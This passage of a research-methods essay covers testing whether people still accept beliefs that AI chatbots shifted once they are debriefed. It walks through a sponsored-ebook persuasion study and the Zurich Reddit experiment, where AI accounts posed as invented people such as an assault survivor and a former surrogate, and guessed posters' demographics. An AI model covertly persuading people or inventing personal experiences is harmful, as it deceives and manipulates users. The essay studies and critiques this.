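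A cost doesn't protect people from persuasion either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's advantage extended to donations of real money, where it raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points. Someone who repeats a costly choice after a debrief may still be under the AI's influence. Repeating it shows only that they want the thing enough to pay for it, knowing what the debrief told them.

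### The book-shopping experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro offered people such a choice before and after a debrief. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to pick one from a catalog of 5,495 well-rated titles, priced at $7.40 on average. The software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it showed, so shoppers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books' quality can't explain why people chose them more often.

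One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and recommended five books at a time. In the placement group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but did nothing else to promote it. In the other three, it also had instructions to persuade people to choose that book. One of these three groups received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels.

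After picking a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. In the debrief, they learned which books the system had been promoting. They then chose again between their book and the dollar, and only this second choice counted.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book before the debrief | Kept it after the debrief | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
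| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Chat, persuasion with a warning | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Chat, persuasion without arousing suspicion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

Some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns because of rounding. The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the ebooks, so they paid people the retail price instead. Nobody knew this when people made their choices.

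### What a drop of five points means

In the main persuasion group, 152 of 404 shoppers (38%) kept their book at first. After the debrief, 26 of them took the dollar instead, while 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to the book. The net loss of 21 keepers was five percentage points of the whole group, but about one in seven of those who had first kept the book.

In the search group, 10 of 133 keepers gave up their book and 5 people switched the other way, a net loss of about one in 27 keepers. Some people evidently change their minds in either direction when asked again, so the net figure is a better guide to the debrief's effect than the number who gave up their book.

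The drop was 4.0 points larger with persuasion than with search, and the published standard errors give a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. It was only 2.0 points larger with persuasion than in the placement group, with an interval of about −1 to 5. This second comparison fits poorly with the idea that people were reacting to the persuasion. The placement chatbot hadn't tried to persuade anyone, and almost three-quarters of its users had picked a book that nobody was promoting. Yet 14 of them gave up their book after the debrief, and only one switched the other way.

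The debrief's tone may be part of the reason. Salvi and colleagues write that it presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, which could put people off a chatbot's recommendation whatever the chatbot had done. The supplement includes the surveys and the chatbots' instructions but not the debrief message, so readers can't judge how strong its wording was.

### Whether the chatbot produced real conviction

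Salvi and colleagues argue that if the chatbot had merely pressured people into taking books they didn't want, those people would have taken the dollar more readily than the others. They didn't, and most of those who kept their book also kept it after the debrief. The researchers conclude that the models "generated genuine conviction".

The first part of this argument is sound. Before the debrief, people in the persuasion group kept their book 4.6 percentage points more often than search users, with an interval from 4.7 points less often to 13.8 points more often. Persuasion is therefore unlikely to have led many people to choose books they disliked.

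Most shoppers showed little conviction. In the persuasion group, 62% preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, although the group had rated their likelihood of reading it within a month at an average of 4.29 out of 5. Some may have planned to borrow the book, but the contrast suggests that people expressed enthusiasm for it without valuing it much.

The 252 people who had already taken the dollar also had no way to show that they now thought less of the book, so the results would look the same even if the debrief had disgusted all of them.

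Nor had everyone in the group picked a sponsored book. The debrief gave the others less reason to reconsider, but the 5.2 points are an average over all of them. The 26 people who gave up their book could therefore represent a much stronger reaction among those whom the chatbot had actually steered:

| Keepers in the persuasion group | Number | Share who gave up their book, if all 26 were among them |
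|---|---|---|
| Everyone who kept a book | 152 | 17% |
| Those with a sponsored book | About 93 | 28% |
| Those who picked a sponsored book because of the persuasion | About 52 | 50% |

The last two numbers assume that people kept sponsored and unsponsored books equally often. The last row also subtracts the 26.8% who would have picked a sponsored book with placement alone. Half is an upper limit, since some of the 26 probably had unsponsored books. The supplement's tables break down the change after the debrief by group but not by whether the person's book was sponsored. That second breakdown would have narrowed the range.

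The second choice also left out the other books, even though the chatbot's main effect was on which of the five books people picked. A shopper who now wished they had picked a different book would still keep the sponsored one if they valued it at more than a dollar.

A stricter test would show people the five books again with their catalog descriptions and let them swap. Suppose the share with a sponsored book then fell from 61.2% to 44%. Persuasion had raised that share 34.4 points above the placement group's 26.8%, and half of that increase, 17.2 points, would remain. The placement group would need the same offer, because rereading the descriptions could change people's minds on its own.

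### The shoppers who had been warned

In the warned group, the share of people who kept their book fell by 5.0 percentage points, almost the same as without a warning. These people knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and they could see which ones. If shoppers give up a book because they learn that it was sponsored, the drop should have been smaller in this group.

One possible reason is that the warning made little impression. Only 39.9% of the group said they had noticed any bias, and the warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Another reason, suggested by Salvi and colleagues, is that labeling a book as sponsored doesn't help people recognize the chatbot's enthusiasm as part of the promotion. If so, they could still learn something important from the debrief.

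Third, people may have been responding to the word "manipulation" or to what they thought the researchers wanted. That would lower the figures for warned and unwarned shoppers alike, and would also explain the drop in the placement group. A dollar does little to prevent this, because someone who wants to look sensible gives up only a book they may have valued at slightly more than a dollar.

The two drops may also be less alike than they seem. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from roughly −3 to 4 points, and the researchers recruited the warned group a few weeks after the unwarned one. A new study could separate the explanations by giving half of the warned shoppers a plain list of the promoted books and the other half a debrief about manipulation. If only the second half gave up their books, the wording would be the cause.

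Economists face the same difficulty when they let people correct their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule, which is evidence that they saw the original choices as mistakes by their own standards. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that such designs involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could also withdraw their support for the rule, which gave them a way to disagree with the lesson. A debrief needs to give shoppers a similar option, for example by saying that people can reasonably keep a promoted book.

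### Measuring how much people value the product

A single offer of a dollar detects a change only in people whose valuation crosses that line. Three invented shoppers show how misleading this can be:

| Value of the book before the debrief | Value after it | Choice when offered $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $2.00 | Keeps the book both times |
| $1.10 | $0.90 | Switches to the dollar |
| $0.80 | $0.00 | Takes the dollar both times |

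The only person who switches is the one whose opinion changed least. On average, the three value their books $1.67 less, but their choices show only that one person switched, not how much the values changed.

Researchers can instead ask people to choose between the book and each of several amounts, such as 50 cents, $1, $2, $4 and $6, and then carry out one of those choices at random. Since any choice might be carried out, people have a reason to answer each honestly. Repeating the list after the debrief shows how far the book's value to them fell, including among people who would have taken the dollar the first time.

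*The Lightbulb Paradox* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2013) used a graded measure of this kind to study how information about energy costs changed what shoppers would pay for an efficient bulb. According to J-PAL, a research center that runs and summarizes randomized trials, the information raised that amount by $2.30 relative to a comparison group. Many shoppers still preferred the old bulbs. A yes-or-no offer at one price could have missed much of the increase.

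The way researchers ask for a price affects the answer. In one common method, people state the most they would pay, a computer draws a price at random, and they buy at that price if it is no higher than their limit. Berry et al. (2011) found that this method gave consistently lower values for a water filter than a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They suggest that people may bid low hoping to influence future prices, or may treat a fixed offer as a hint about what the filter is worth. If researchers use the same method before and after the debrief, much of this bias should cancel out when they calculate the change in value.

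### What a costly choice leaves out

Researchers still need the separate question about the method, because the repeated choice doesn't show whether a shopper objects to the sale or has lost interest in the product. A shopper who is furious about the chatbot can keep the book because it looks good, and one who would have enjoyed the book can take the dollar as a protest.

For a factual belief, researchers can use a bet to keep protest from affecting the answer. Suppose they offer the four householders either £5 for certain or £10 if an engineer later finds that a heat pump would be cheaper for them to run. At 73%, the bet is worth £7.30 on average, so all four should take it before the debrief. Afterwards, Hanna and Karl are back at 40%, where the bet is worth only £4, so they should switch to the £5. Ruth and Owen should keep the bet. Neither option rewards or punishes the company that sells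 heat pumps, so Owen can act on his belief without seeming to approve of the sales pitch. Some people dislike any gamble, but they would dislike it both before and after the debrief.

The reward has to be worth more to people who still hold the belief. A voucher for an engineer's visit would be a poor choice, because Hanna might want the visit more once she has stopped trusting the chatbot's figure. Researchers should also delay the consequence until people have made their choice after the debrief. Participants in the petition experiments signed before the debrief, which suits a study of persuasion, but researchers studying endorsement should not submit a signature until the person has confirmed it after the debrief.

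## Choosing comparison groups and calculating the result

An answer given after a debrief means little until researchers compare it with another answer. The simplest comparison is with the same people's earlier ratings. Suppose a group's average confidence that a heat pump would be cheaper is 40 before talking to the chatbot, 55 after the conversation and 50 after the debrief. The retained share is:

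retained share = (third rating − first rating) / (second rating − first rating) = (50 − 40) / (55 − 40) = 0.67, or 67%

The other third of the shift disappeared, but the debrief may not have removed all of it, because people also forget arguments and lose enthusiasm. To find out how much would have disappeared anyway, researchers can randomly assign a second group to read an unrelated text of the same length before the third rating. If this group's rating falls from 55 to 53, the debrief accounts for only 3 of the 5 points lost. The 10 points that remained after the debrief are then 77% of the 13 that would have remained without it.

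The drift can be much larger over a longer period. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after political conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. A researcher who asked debriefed people again after a month, without a comparison group, could easily mistake the effect of forgetting for an effect of the debrief.

If the comparison group answers on the same day, its members can read the debrief straight after the third rating, only a few minutes later than the other group. Leaving people misled for a month is hard to justify, so for a later follow-up, researchers could use material that people haven't seen as the comparison, as Greene and Murphy did with false news stories. For example, a chatbot could argue about one of two topics, chosen at random, and people would rate both. This shows whether any influence survives the debrief, but not how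 much would have survived without it.

### What the other groups rule out

Three more groups help to explain the 3 points that the debrief removed. All the averages here are invented:

| Conversation | Before the third rating | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Full debrief, including a correction | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Persuasion | Unrelated text | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| Persuasion | Debrief without the correction | 40 | 55 | 52 |
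| Neutral | Full debrief, including a correction | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Neutral | Unrelated text | 40 | 41 | 41 |

In the neutral conversation, participants talk with an AI about an unrelated topic, as in *Just the Facts*. Ratings in that study rose by one point after the neutral conversation, so the chatbot's arguments account for 14 of the 15 points in the persuasion groups. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because earlier studies of conspiracy theories had found almost no change after unrelated conversations. Omitting the group is reasonable when the topic and participants are similar to those in earlier studies, but researchers with a new topic have no such evidence.

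People who had the neutral conversation can still read the debrief if it describes what the chatbot told others. In the table, their ratings fell by 2 points. The chatbot hadn't persuaded them of anything, so they can't have been rejecting its influence. The correction may have given them new evidence, or they may have guessed from the text which answer the researchers wanted. The search-page shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* were nearly such a group, and the debrief hardly changed how many of them kept their book.

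To measure how much of the chatbot's influence survived, researchers can subtract the neutral groups' third ratings from those of the persuasion groups:

surviving influence = (50 − 39) / (53 − 41) = 11 / 12, or 92%

So the same study can produce 67%, 77% or 92%. The first figure describes people's final beliefs, the second adjusts for drift, and the third also adjusts for the debrief's effect on people whom nobody persuaded. Researchers should state which figure they are reporting.

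The choice of comparison group affects published results too. In the COVID-19 study by Clayton and colleagues, 59% of the misinformation's effect remained after the debrief, but the comparison group, which saw harmless material, didn't read a debrief before answering. If a debrief would have lowered that group's vaccine hesitancy by 2 points, the remaining effect would be 10.4 of 14.3 points, or 73%.

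The group whose debrief left out the correction ended at 52, 1 point below the group that read the unrelated text. Learning about the chatbot's instructions therefore removed 1 point, and the correction removed the other 2.

### Averaging before dividing

Researchers should calculate the share from group averages. It may seem more precise to work out a share for each person and then average the shares, but this can go badly wrong when someone has barely moved:

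| Person | First | Second | Third | Individual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 60 | 0.67 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.50 |
| C | 40 | 49 | 46 | 0.67 |
| D | 40 | 41 | 44 | 4.00 |
| Average | 40 | 55 | 50 | 1.46 |

The group averages give 67%, while the average of the individual shares is 146%, as if the debrief had strengthened the belief. If D's second rating had been 39, D's share would be −4 and the average −54%. If it had been 40, D would have no share, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

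A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that when the denominator can come close to zero, a ratio may have no true average for the sample mean to approach. In one such case, the mean of many ratios is no more informative than a single ratio.

The group share has the same weakness if the whole group hardly moved. One of Shen and colleagues' prosocial groups shifted by −0.36 points, so a rise of one point above the first rating by the end would have produced a share of −2.8. Franz recommends a confidence interval called Fieller's, which shows when this is a problem. To find it, researchers try out possible values s for the share and calculate, for each person:

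(third rating − first rating) − s × (second rating − first rating)

For each possible share s of the initial shift that could remain after the debrief, researchers subtract s times each person's initial shift from their remaining change. The 95% interval contains every s for which the average difference is not significantly different from zero. Suppose 400 people take part, the initial shift and the remaining change each have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the average shift is 15 points and 10 remain, the share is 67% and the interval runs from 58% to 75%. If the average shift is 2 points and 1.33 remain, the share is still 67%, but the interval runs from −700% to 186%. If the average shift isn't significantly different from zero, the interval has no limits at one or both ends, and researchers should report the changes in points and leave out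 the share.

### Letting chance pick the AI's side

None of these groups shows whether people would have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which side the AI argues. Loewenstein and colleagues did something similar with end-of-life forms, giving some people a form with one answer marked and others a form with the opposite answer marked.

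Suppose half the participants talk to a chatbot that argues for a 20 mph speed limit in their town, and the other half talk to one that argues against it. Everyone gets an equally full debrief. A person counts as endorsing the change if their rating moved towards the chatbot's side and they still accept that side's conclusion after the debrief. Suppose 80% of each group meet both conditions.

Each person has two possible answers, one for each side the chatbot might have argued, and we see only one of them. But chance formed the groups, so each tells us about the whole sample. Out of every 100 people, 20 would not endorse the change if the chatbot argued for the limit, and 20 would not if it argued against. If these are all different people, 40 would refuse in one case or the other. The remaining 60 would endorse whichever change they got. Any overlap between the two sets of 20 leaves more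 than 60. In general:

share who would endorse either ≥ share endorsing "for" + share endorsing "against" − 1

The share can't exceed the smaller of the two percentages, so here it lies between 60% and 80%. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) credits these limits to a 1951 theorem by Maurice Fréchet. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that random assignment can't narrow this range, because it gives no information about how one person's two answers are related. If the answers were independent, the share would be 64%.

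The bound needs no assumption about that relationship, but it does need several others:

- Chance alone decides which side the chatbot argues.
- The percentages include everyone in each group. If only half of each group moves and 80% of those people endorse the change, the figure for each group is 40%, and the bound falls to zero.
- The two conclusions conflict. Someone who would accept "probably a good idea" after one conversation and "not certain to work" after the other hasn't contradicted themselves.
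- One participant's conversation doesn't affect another's answer.
- The chatbot argues the side it was given. In Costello and colleagues' fourth study, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where its instructions were to promote it.

The 60% is also an estimate. With 400 people in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 66%.

A single conversation will rarely win over 80% of people on both sides. If the figure is 55% on each side, at least 10% would endorse either change, and at 45% on each side the bound is zero. Researchers can sometimes get a higher bound by calculating it separately for different kinds of people. Suppose half the sample trusts AI and endorses the change 85% of the time on either side, while the other half does so 5% of the time. The overall figure is 45% on each side, but the bound is 70% for the trusting half and therefore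 35% for the whole sample. Trust in AI is worth measuring beforehand because Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved more readily in both directions.

A high bound makes endorsement poor evidence that the influence was legitimate. If 80% of people endorse the change whichever side the chatbot argues, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, so a person's endorsement is no evidence of whether the chatbot led them to the better conclusion. On a factual question, one of the two groups would be mostly wrong but would endorse the change as often as the other. If 80% endorsed the true conclusion and only 40% the false one, the ratio would be 2, and an endorsement would double the odds that the conclusion was true.

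This doesn't prove that the chatbot did anything wrong. There may be good arguments on both sides, and a reasonable person who has heard only one side may accept it. With preferences, both outcomes may be fine. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a passage in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that some people will be content whichever way they are nudged. He argues that asking people still limits what others may do to them, even when their answers can't settle which of two outcomes is better. Likewise, researchers can use endorsement to identify influence that people reject, but they need another way to judge the influence when people would accept either change.

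Any correction should come after the endorsement question. In Costello and colleagues' fourth study, the corrective conversation reversed the increases in belief but preserved the decreases. This difference may have been a response to the new evidence in that conversation.

### Errors that change the answer

It seems natural to ask only the people whose belief moved whether they accept the change. But different chatbots move different people. Suppose careful people endorse a change 50% of the time and trusting people 90% of the time, whatever the chatbot's method:

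| Chatbot | Careful people who moved | Trusting people who moved | Endorse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 30 | 10 | 15 + 9 = 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Manipulative | 10 | 30 | 5 + 27 = 32 of 40 (80%) |

The manipulative chatbot looks better only because it moved more trusting people. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that selecting people by something the experiment may have changed can bias a comparison in either direction and by any amount. The paper found this practice, or statistical adjustments with the same flaw, in 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals.

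Researchers should ask everyone the questions and report how many people changed their belief and accept the new one, how many changed it and reject the new one, and how many didn't change it. They can compare trusting and careful people if they measured trust before the conversation. Excluding people who fail a question about the debrief makes the groups less comparable, because researchers can't exclude the equivalent people from the group that hasn't read it.

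To see how much dropouts can matter, suppose 50 of 100 people would accept their new belief and 50 would reject it, but 20 of the second group are so annoyed by the debrief that they close the survey. The acceptance rate among the remaining 80 is 63%. Researchers don't know how the missing 20 would have answered, so they should also report the extremes, which are 50% if all 20 would have rejected the belief and 70% if all 20 would have accepted it.

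Disclosure doesn't always drive people away. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card left before starting to chat. But these people hadn't yet been through a deceptive conversation, and studies with long follow-ups lose far more people. Greene and Murphy's final sample was 1,547 of the 4,228 people who had completed the original study, or 37%. Of the 1,547, 22% still believed the contact-tracing story. The figure for all 4,228 would be 8% if none of the missing people believed it and 71% if all of them did. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the range shows how much the result depends on the missing people being similar to those who stayed.

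Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time. This is called regression to the mean, and it also affected the DISARM experiment. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed how easily it can be mistaken for influence. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness and were told after each one that a group rating was on the screen but that they couldn't see it. Half an hour later, they rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the group ratings, even though they had never seen them. The computer had tended to assign higher group ratings to faces that a student had rated low, and the student's low ratings would have risen anyway. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen took the first ratings into account.

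The same thing can inflate a belief shift. Suppose the average rating in the population is 50, but researchers recruit people with an average of 30 so that the chatbot has room to move them. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.7, the recruits' next rating would average 36 without any persuasion:

expected rating = 50 + 0.7 × (30 − 50) = 36

If the chatbot moves participants from 30 to 45 and the debrief brings them back to 40, the simple retained share is 67%. Measured from 36 instead of 30, only 4 of 9 points remain, or 44%. *Regression to the mean* (2005) reports that regression effects grow with measurement error, so a single slider is more vulnerable to them than an average of several questions.

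A neutral group recruited in the same way solves most of this. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) added a control group to the kind of experiment that Yu and Chen had criticized. They confirmed the distortion but also found real social influence. Regression to the mean is therefore a reason to add a comparison group rather than to dismiss every shift.

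People may have lost part of the change even if the debrief had no significant effect. Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points and the debrief lowers their ratings by 2, with a 95% interval from −2 to 6. The interval includes a fall of 6 points, so the study can't rule out that people lost half of the shift. The same caution applies to the nonsignificant debrief effect in Clayton and colleagues' COVID-19 study.

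To show that an effect is small, researchers need to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set limits of 3.7 points in either direction for the effect of their AI label, and the 90% interval, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, fell inside them. Even a debrief effect of exactly zero would show only that ratings stayed the same, which could be due to belief perseverance.

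### How many people to recruit

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × 7.85 × SD² × (1 − R²) / difference²

SD is the standard deviation of the final ratings, and R² is the fraction of their variation that earlier ratings explain. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of 27.1 points, and when planning it they assumed that the first rating would explain 45% of the variation. With these figures, detecting a five-point debrief effect takes:

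n = 2 × 7.85 × 27.1² × 0.55 / 5² = 254 people per group

The second rating will probably predict the third better than this, which would lower the number of people needed. But people may vary widely in how they react to a debrief, which would raise it. Costello and colleagues report an average fall of 19.2 points during their debrief in the first study, with a t-statistic of 18.3. If about 546 people were in that group, the standard deviation of the falls was 19.2 × √546 / 18.3, or 24.5 points. Using this standard deviation for the change in both groups, with no further adjustment, gives 377 people per group. Recruiting 400 per group would cover both estimates and allow for a few dropouts.

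Other goals need different numbers:

| Goal | People per group | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a five-point debrief effect | 254 to 377 | 2 |
| Show that the effect is smaller than five points, if it is really zero | 277, using the assumptions behind the 254 | 2 |
| Detect a five-point difference between the debrief's effects on persuaded and unpersuaded people | 508 to 754 | 4 |
| Detect a five-point difference in a yes-or-no endorsement rate near 50% | Almost 1,600 | 2 |

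The third goal needs twice as many people per group because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. If a study of 3,000 people is too expensive, researchers should at least keep the persuaded group that rates its belief before reading the debrief. Without that group, they can't tell the debrief's effect from ordinary drift in belief.

### Reporting checklist

The example entries describe an invented study. 300 people finished the study in each of the five groups listed in this section's first table.

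| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| How people entered each group | "After the first rating, a computer assigned 1,560 people at random to five equal groups." |
| Who could take part | "We recruited people with first ratings between 25 and 60." |
| Exact wording and timing of the debrief and questions | "The appendix has every screen in order. The third rating came two minutes after the debrief." |
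| Whether the AI did as instructed | "It argued the assigned side in 96% of conversations, and we analyzed all of them." |
| Average ratings in every group | "40, 55 and 50 with the full debrief; 40, 55 and 53 without it." |
| Debrief effect in points | "A fall of 3 points (95% interval −0.2 to 6.2)." |
| Retained share, its formula and its interval | "67% of the shift, calculated from group averages, with a Fieller interval." |
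| Smallest effect that would matter | "Before collecting data, we chose five points." |
| Belief and method endorsement together | "Of 300 people, 120 accept both, 75 only the belief, 45 only the method and 60 neither." |
| People lost after the debrief | "Twelve of the 312 people in each group left before the end. With the full debrief, belief acceptance is 65% among the rest, and between 63% and 66% if we include those who left." |
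| Results for each assigned stance, if the AI argued both sides | "55% and 58% endorsed the change, so at least 13% would have endorsed either." |

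## Telling people who never agreed to take part

Participants in the persuasion experiments described so far had signed up for a study, even when the researchers hid its purpose. Researchers have more to explain to people who never signed up, starting with the fact that there was a study. The best-known case is an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million subscribers where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

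### What the researchers did

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the forum from accounts that looked like ordinary users. Their own draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which names no authors, describes the procedure:

1. Software skipped any post that the AI couldn't answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The community version had been trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum before.
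3. The AI wrote 16 replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the winning reply went up after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The forum has its own measure of persuasion. Posters who find a reply convincing enough to reconsider or modify their view award it a "delta" (Δ). The draft compares how often each kind of comment earned one:

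| Source of the comment | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI had commented on 1,061 posts by then, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted by its author, which left 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. If the three AI groups were about equal in size, the percentages in the table work out to about 70 deltas. The rest probably came from deleted posts and from comments that the draft didn't count because the experiment was still running when the team wrote it.

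The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes instructions that forbade the AI to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Willison points out that people who invent personal stories may win more arguments than people who stick to the truth, with or without AI. Excluding deleted posts could also have distorted the result, because a reply might affect whether someone deletes their post.

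Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, had a separate AI model label 1,532 of the AI-written comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault. Another argued against a ban on paid surrogacy and said it had worked as a surrogate mother. According to The Decoder, the researchers who ran the experiment falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

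### How the forum found out

The researchers had planned from the start to reveal the experiment once it was over. On March 17, 2025, they wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators. Logan MacGregor, who had only recently become a moderator, said on the podcast Community Signal that he found the message at about six in the morning while checking the moderators' mail, and that their first questions included whether it was real.

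Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reprints the passages that the moderators later made public. In them, the researchers said they had used multiple accounts and had not disclosed the AI because disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the topic's importance justified it.

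These passages don't mention the invented identities or the guesses about people's age, ethnicity and politics. They don't identify any of the AI's comments or include an offer to remove anyone's data. The moderators learned more from the draft results, which came with the message, and by asking further questions. MacGregor called the researchers "extremely forthcoming" at this stage. The researchers handed over the account names and the documents they had submitted to the university's ethics committee.

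The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that the researchers then asked to "debrief" the forum. The moderators wanted an apology to the community and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. After 40 days, on April 26, the moderators told the forum about the experiment themselves. They called it unauthorized, included the researchers' explanation, listed the accounts and wrote, "We think this was wrong." They withheld the researchers' names to protect them.

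The moderators had good reason to tell their members what they thought. But the announcement would have been a slanted debrief before an endorsement question, because it contained the moderators' verdict as well as the facts. It was also a single public post, so a person who had awarded a delta to the AI would find out only by seeing it and checking the listed accounts against their own old threads.

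### The responses

Users wrote about 1,500 comments under the announcement within days. They called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". MacGregor removed a death threat from the thread, and one researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*, worked with the moderators to remove the AI's comments.

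The university's first response was milder, telling the moderators that the project "yields important insights", that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee formally warned the principal investigator. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the committee had given the researchers nonbinding advice beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. The university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

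The researchers at first defended themselves on the forum, arguing that "an unaware setting was necessary". Within days they agreed not to publish, and then issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) notes that Reddit has since put more effort into checking that its users are human. Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?* (2026) reports that the company now uses AI to look for fake accounts. The unpublished draft is still circulating.

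### The people nobody asked

Nobody seems to have asked the people who awarded the deltas whether they still held their changed views. Just after the apology, MacGregor was still wondering whether the moderators could notify the users who had interacted with the AI accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed's later analysis covers what the AI wrote but does not cover what happened to its readers' opinions.

The posters could have answered that they still held their new view or that they no longer did. Suppose one poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages, and awarded a delta to the argument that unequal pay would cause resentment between departments. The poster can judge that argument without knowing who wrote it. They could be furious about the experiment and still keep the new view, as Owen kept his belief about heat pumps.

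Suppose another poster wanted to ban paid surrogacy until a former surrogate mother described how well it had gone for her, but both she and her story were invented. If that story was the only thing that changed the poster's mind, they should return to their old view, as Hanna did, and they might do so quite calmly.

We can't tell from the anger on the forum how many people were in either position. The 137 deltas came from at most 137 people. If each had written one comment under the announcement, that would be only about 9% of the 1,500. Most of the people who complained had therefore not awarded the AI a delta. Some may have changed their minds while reading without saying so, but nobody knows how many. MacGregor had come across one of the accounts before he became a moderator. It didn't persuade him, because he took it for part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign.

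The complaints also didn't depend on whether the AI's conclusions were right. People objected to the lack of consent, the broken rules, the false identities, the profiling and the damage to trust on the forum. Willison, for example, found it "abhorrent" that a made-up anecdote could have influenced his opinion, but didn't name an opinion that it had influenced. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens of the comments and found most of them reasonable.

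The backlash is strong evidence that many people found the method unacceptable, including moderators, users, Reddit's management and several scholars of research ethics. Most of them had no changed belief to defend or regret. The backlash doesn't show what share of the forum objected, and the comments probably overstate it, because people who didn't mind had little reason to comment. A survey would probably understate it, because, as Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) point out in *Unexpected expectations*, people with the most negative attitudes towards research are the least likely to take part in it.

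Two commenters on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about whether it matters who wrote a persuasive comment. One wrote that they change their mind online only when they feel they are talking to a real person. The other asked why it mattered who wrote the words if the words had an effect. If both had awarded deltas to the AI, the first would have had more to reconsider, but researchers could have learned this only by asking them.

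A follow-up would still have had trouble measuring how much of each change remained. A delta marks a change of view but not its size, and some posters award one for a small concession. Nobody had rated their belief from 0 to 100 before the AI replied, so researchers couldn't calculate what share of the original shift had lasted.

### Why permission afterwards is not enough

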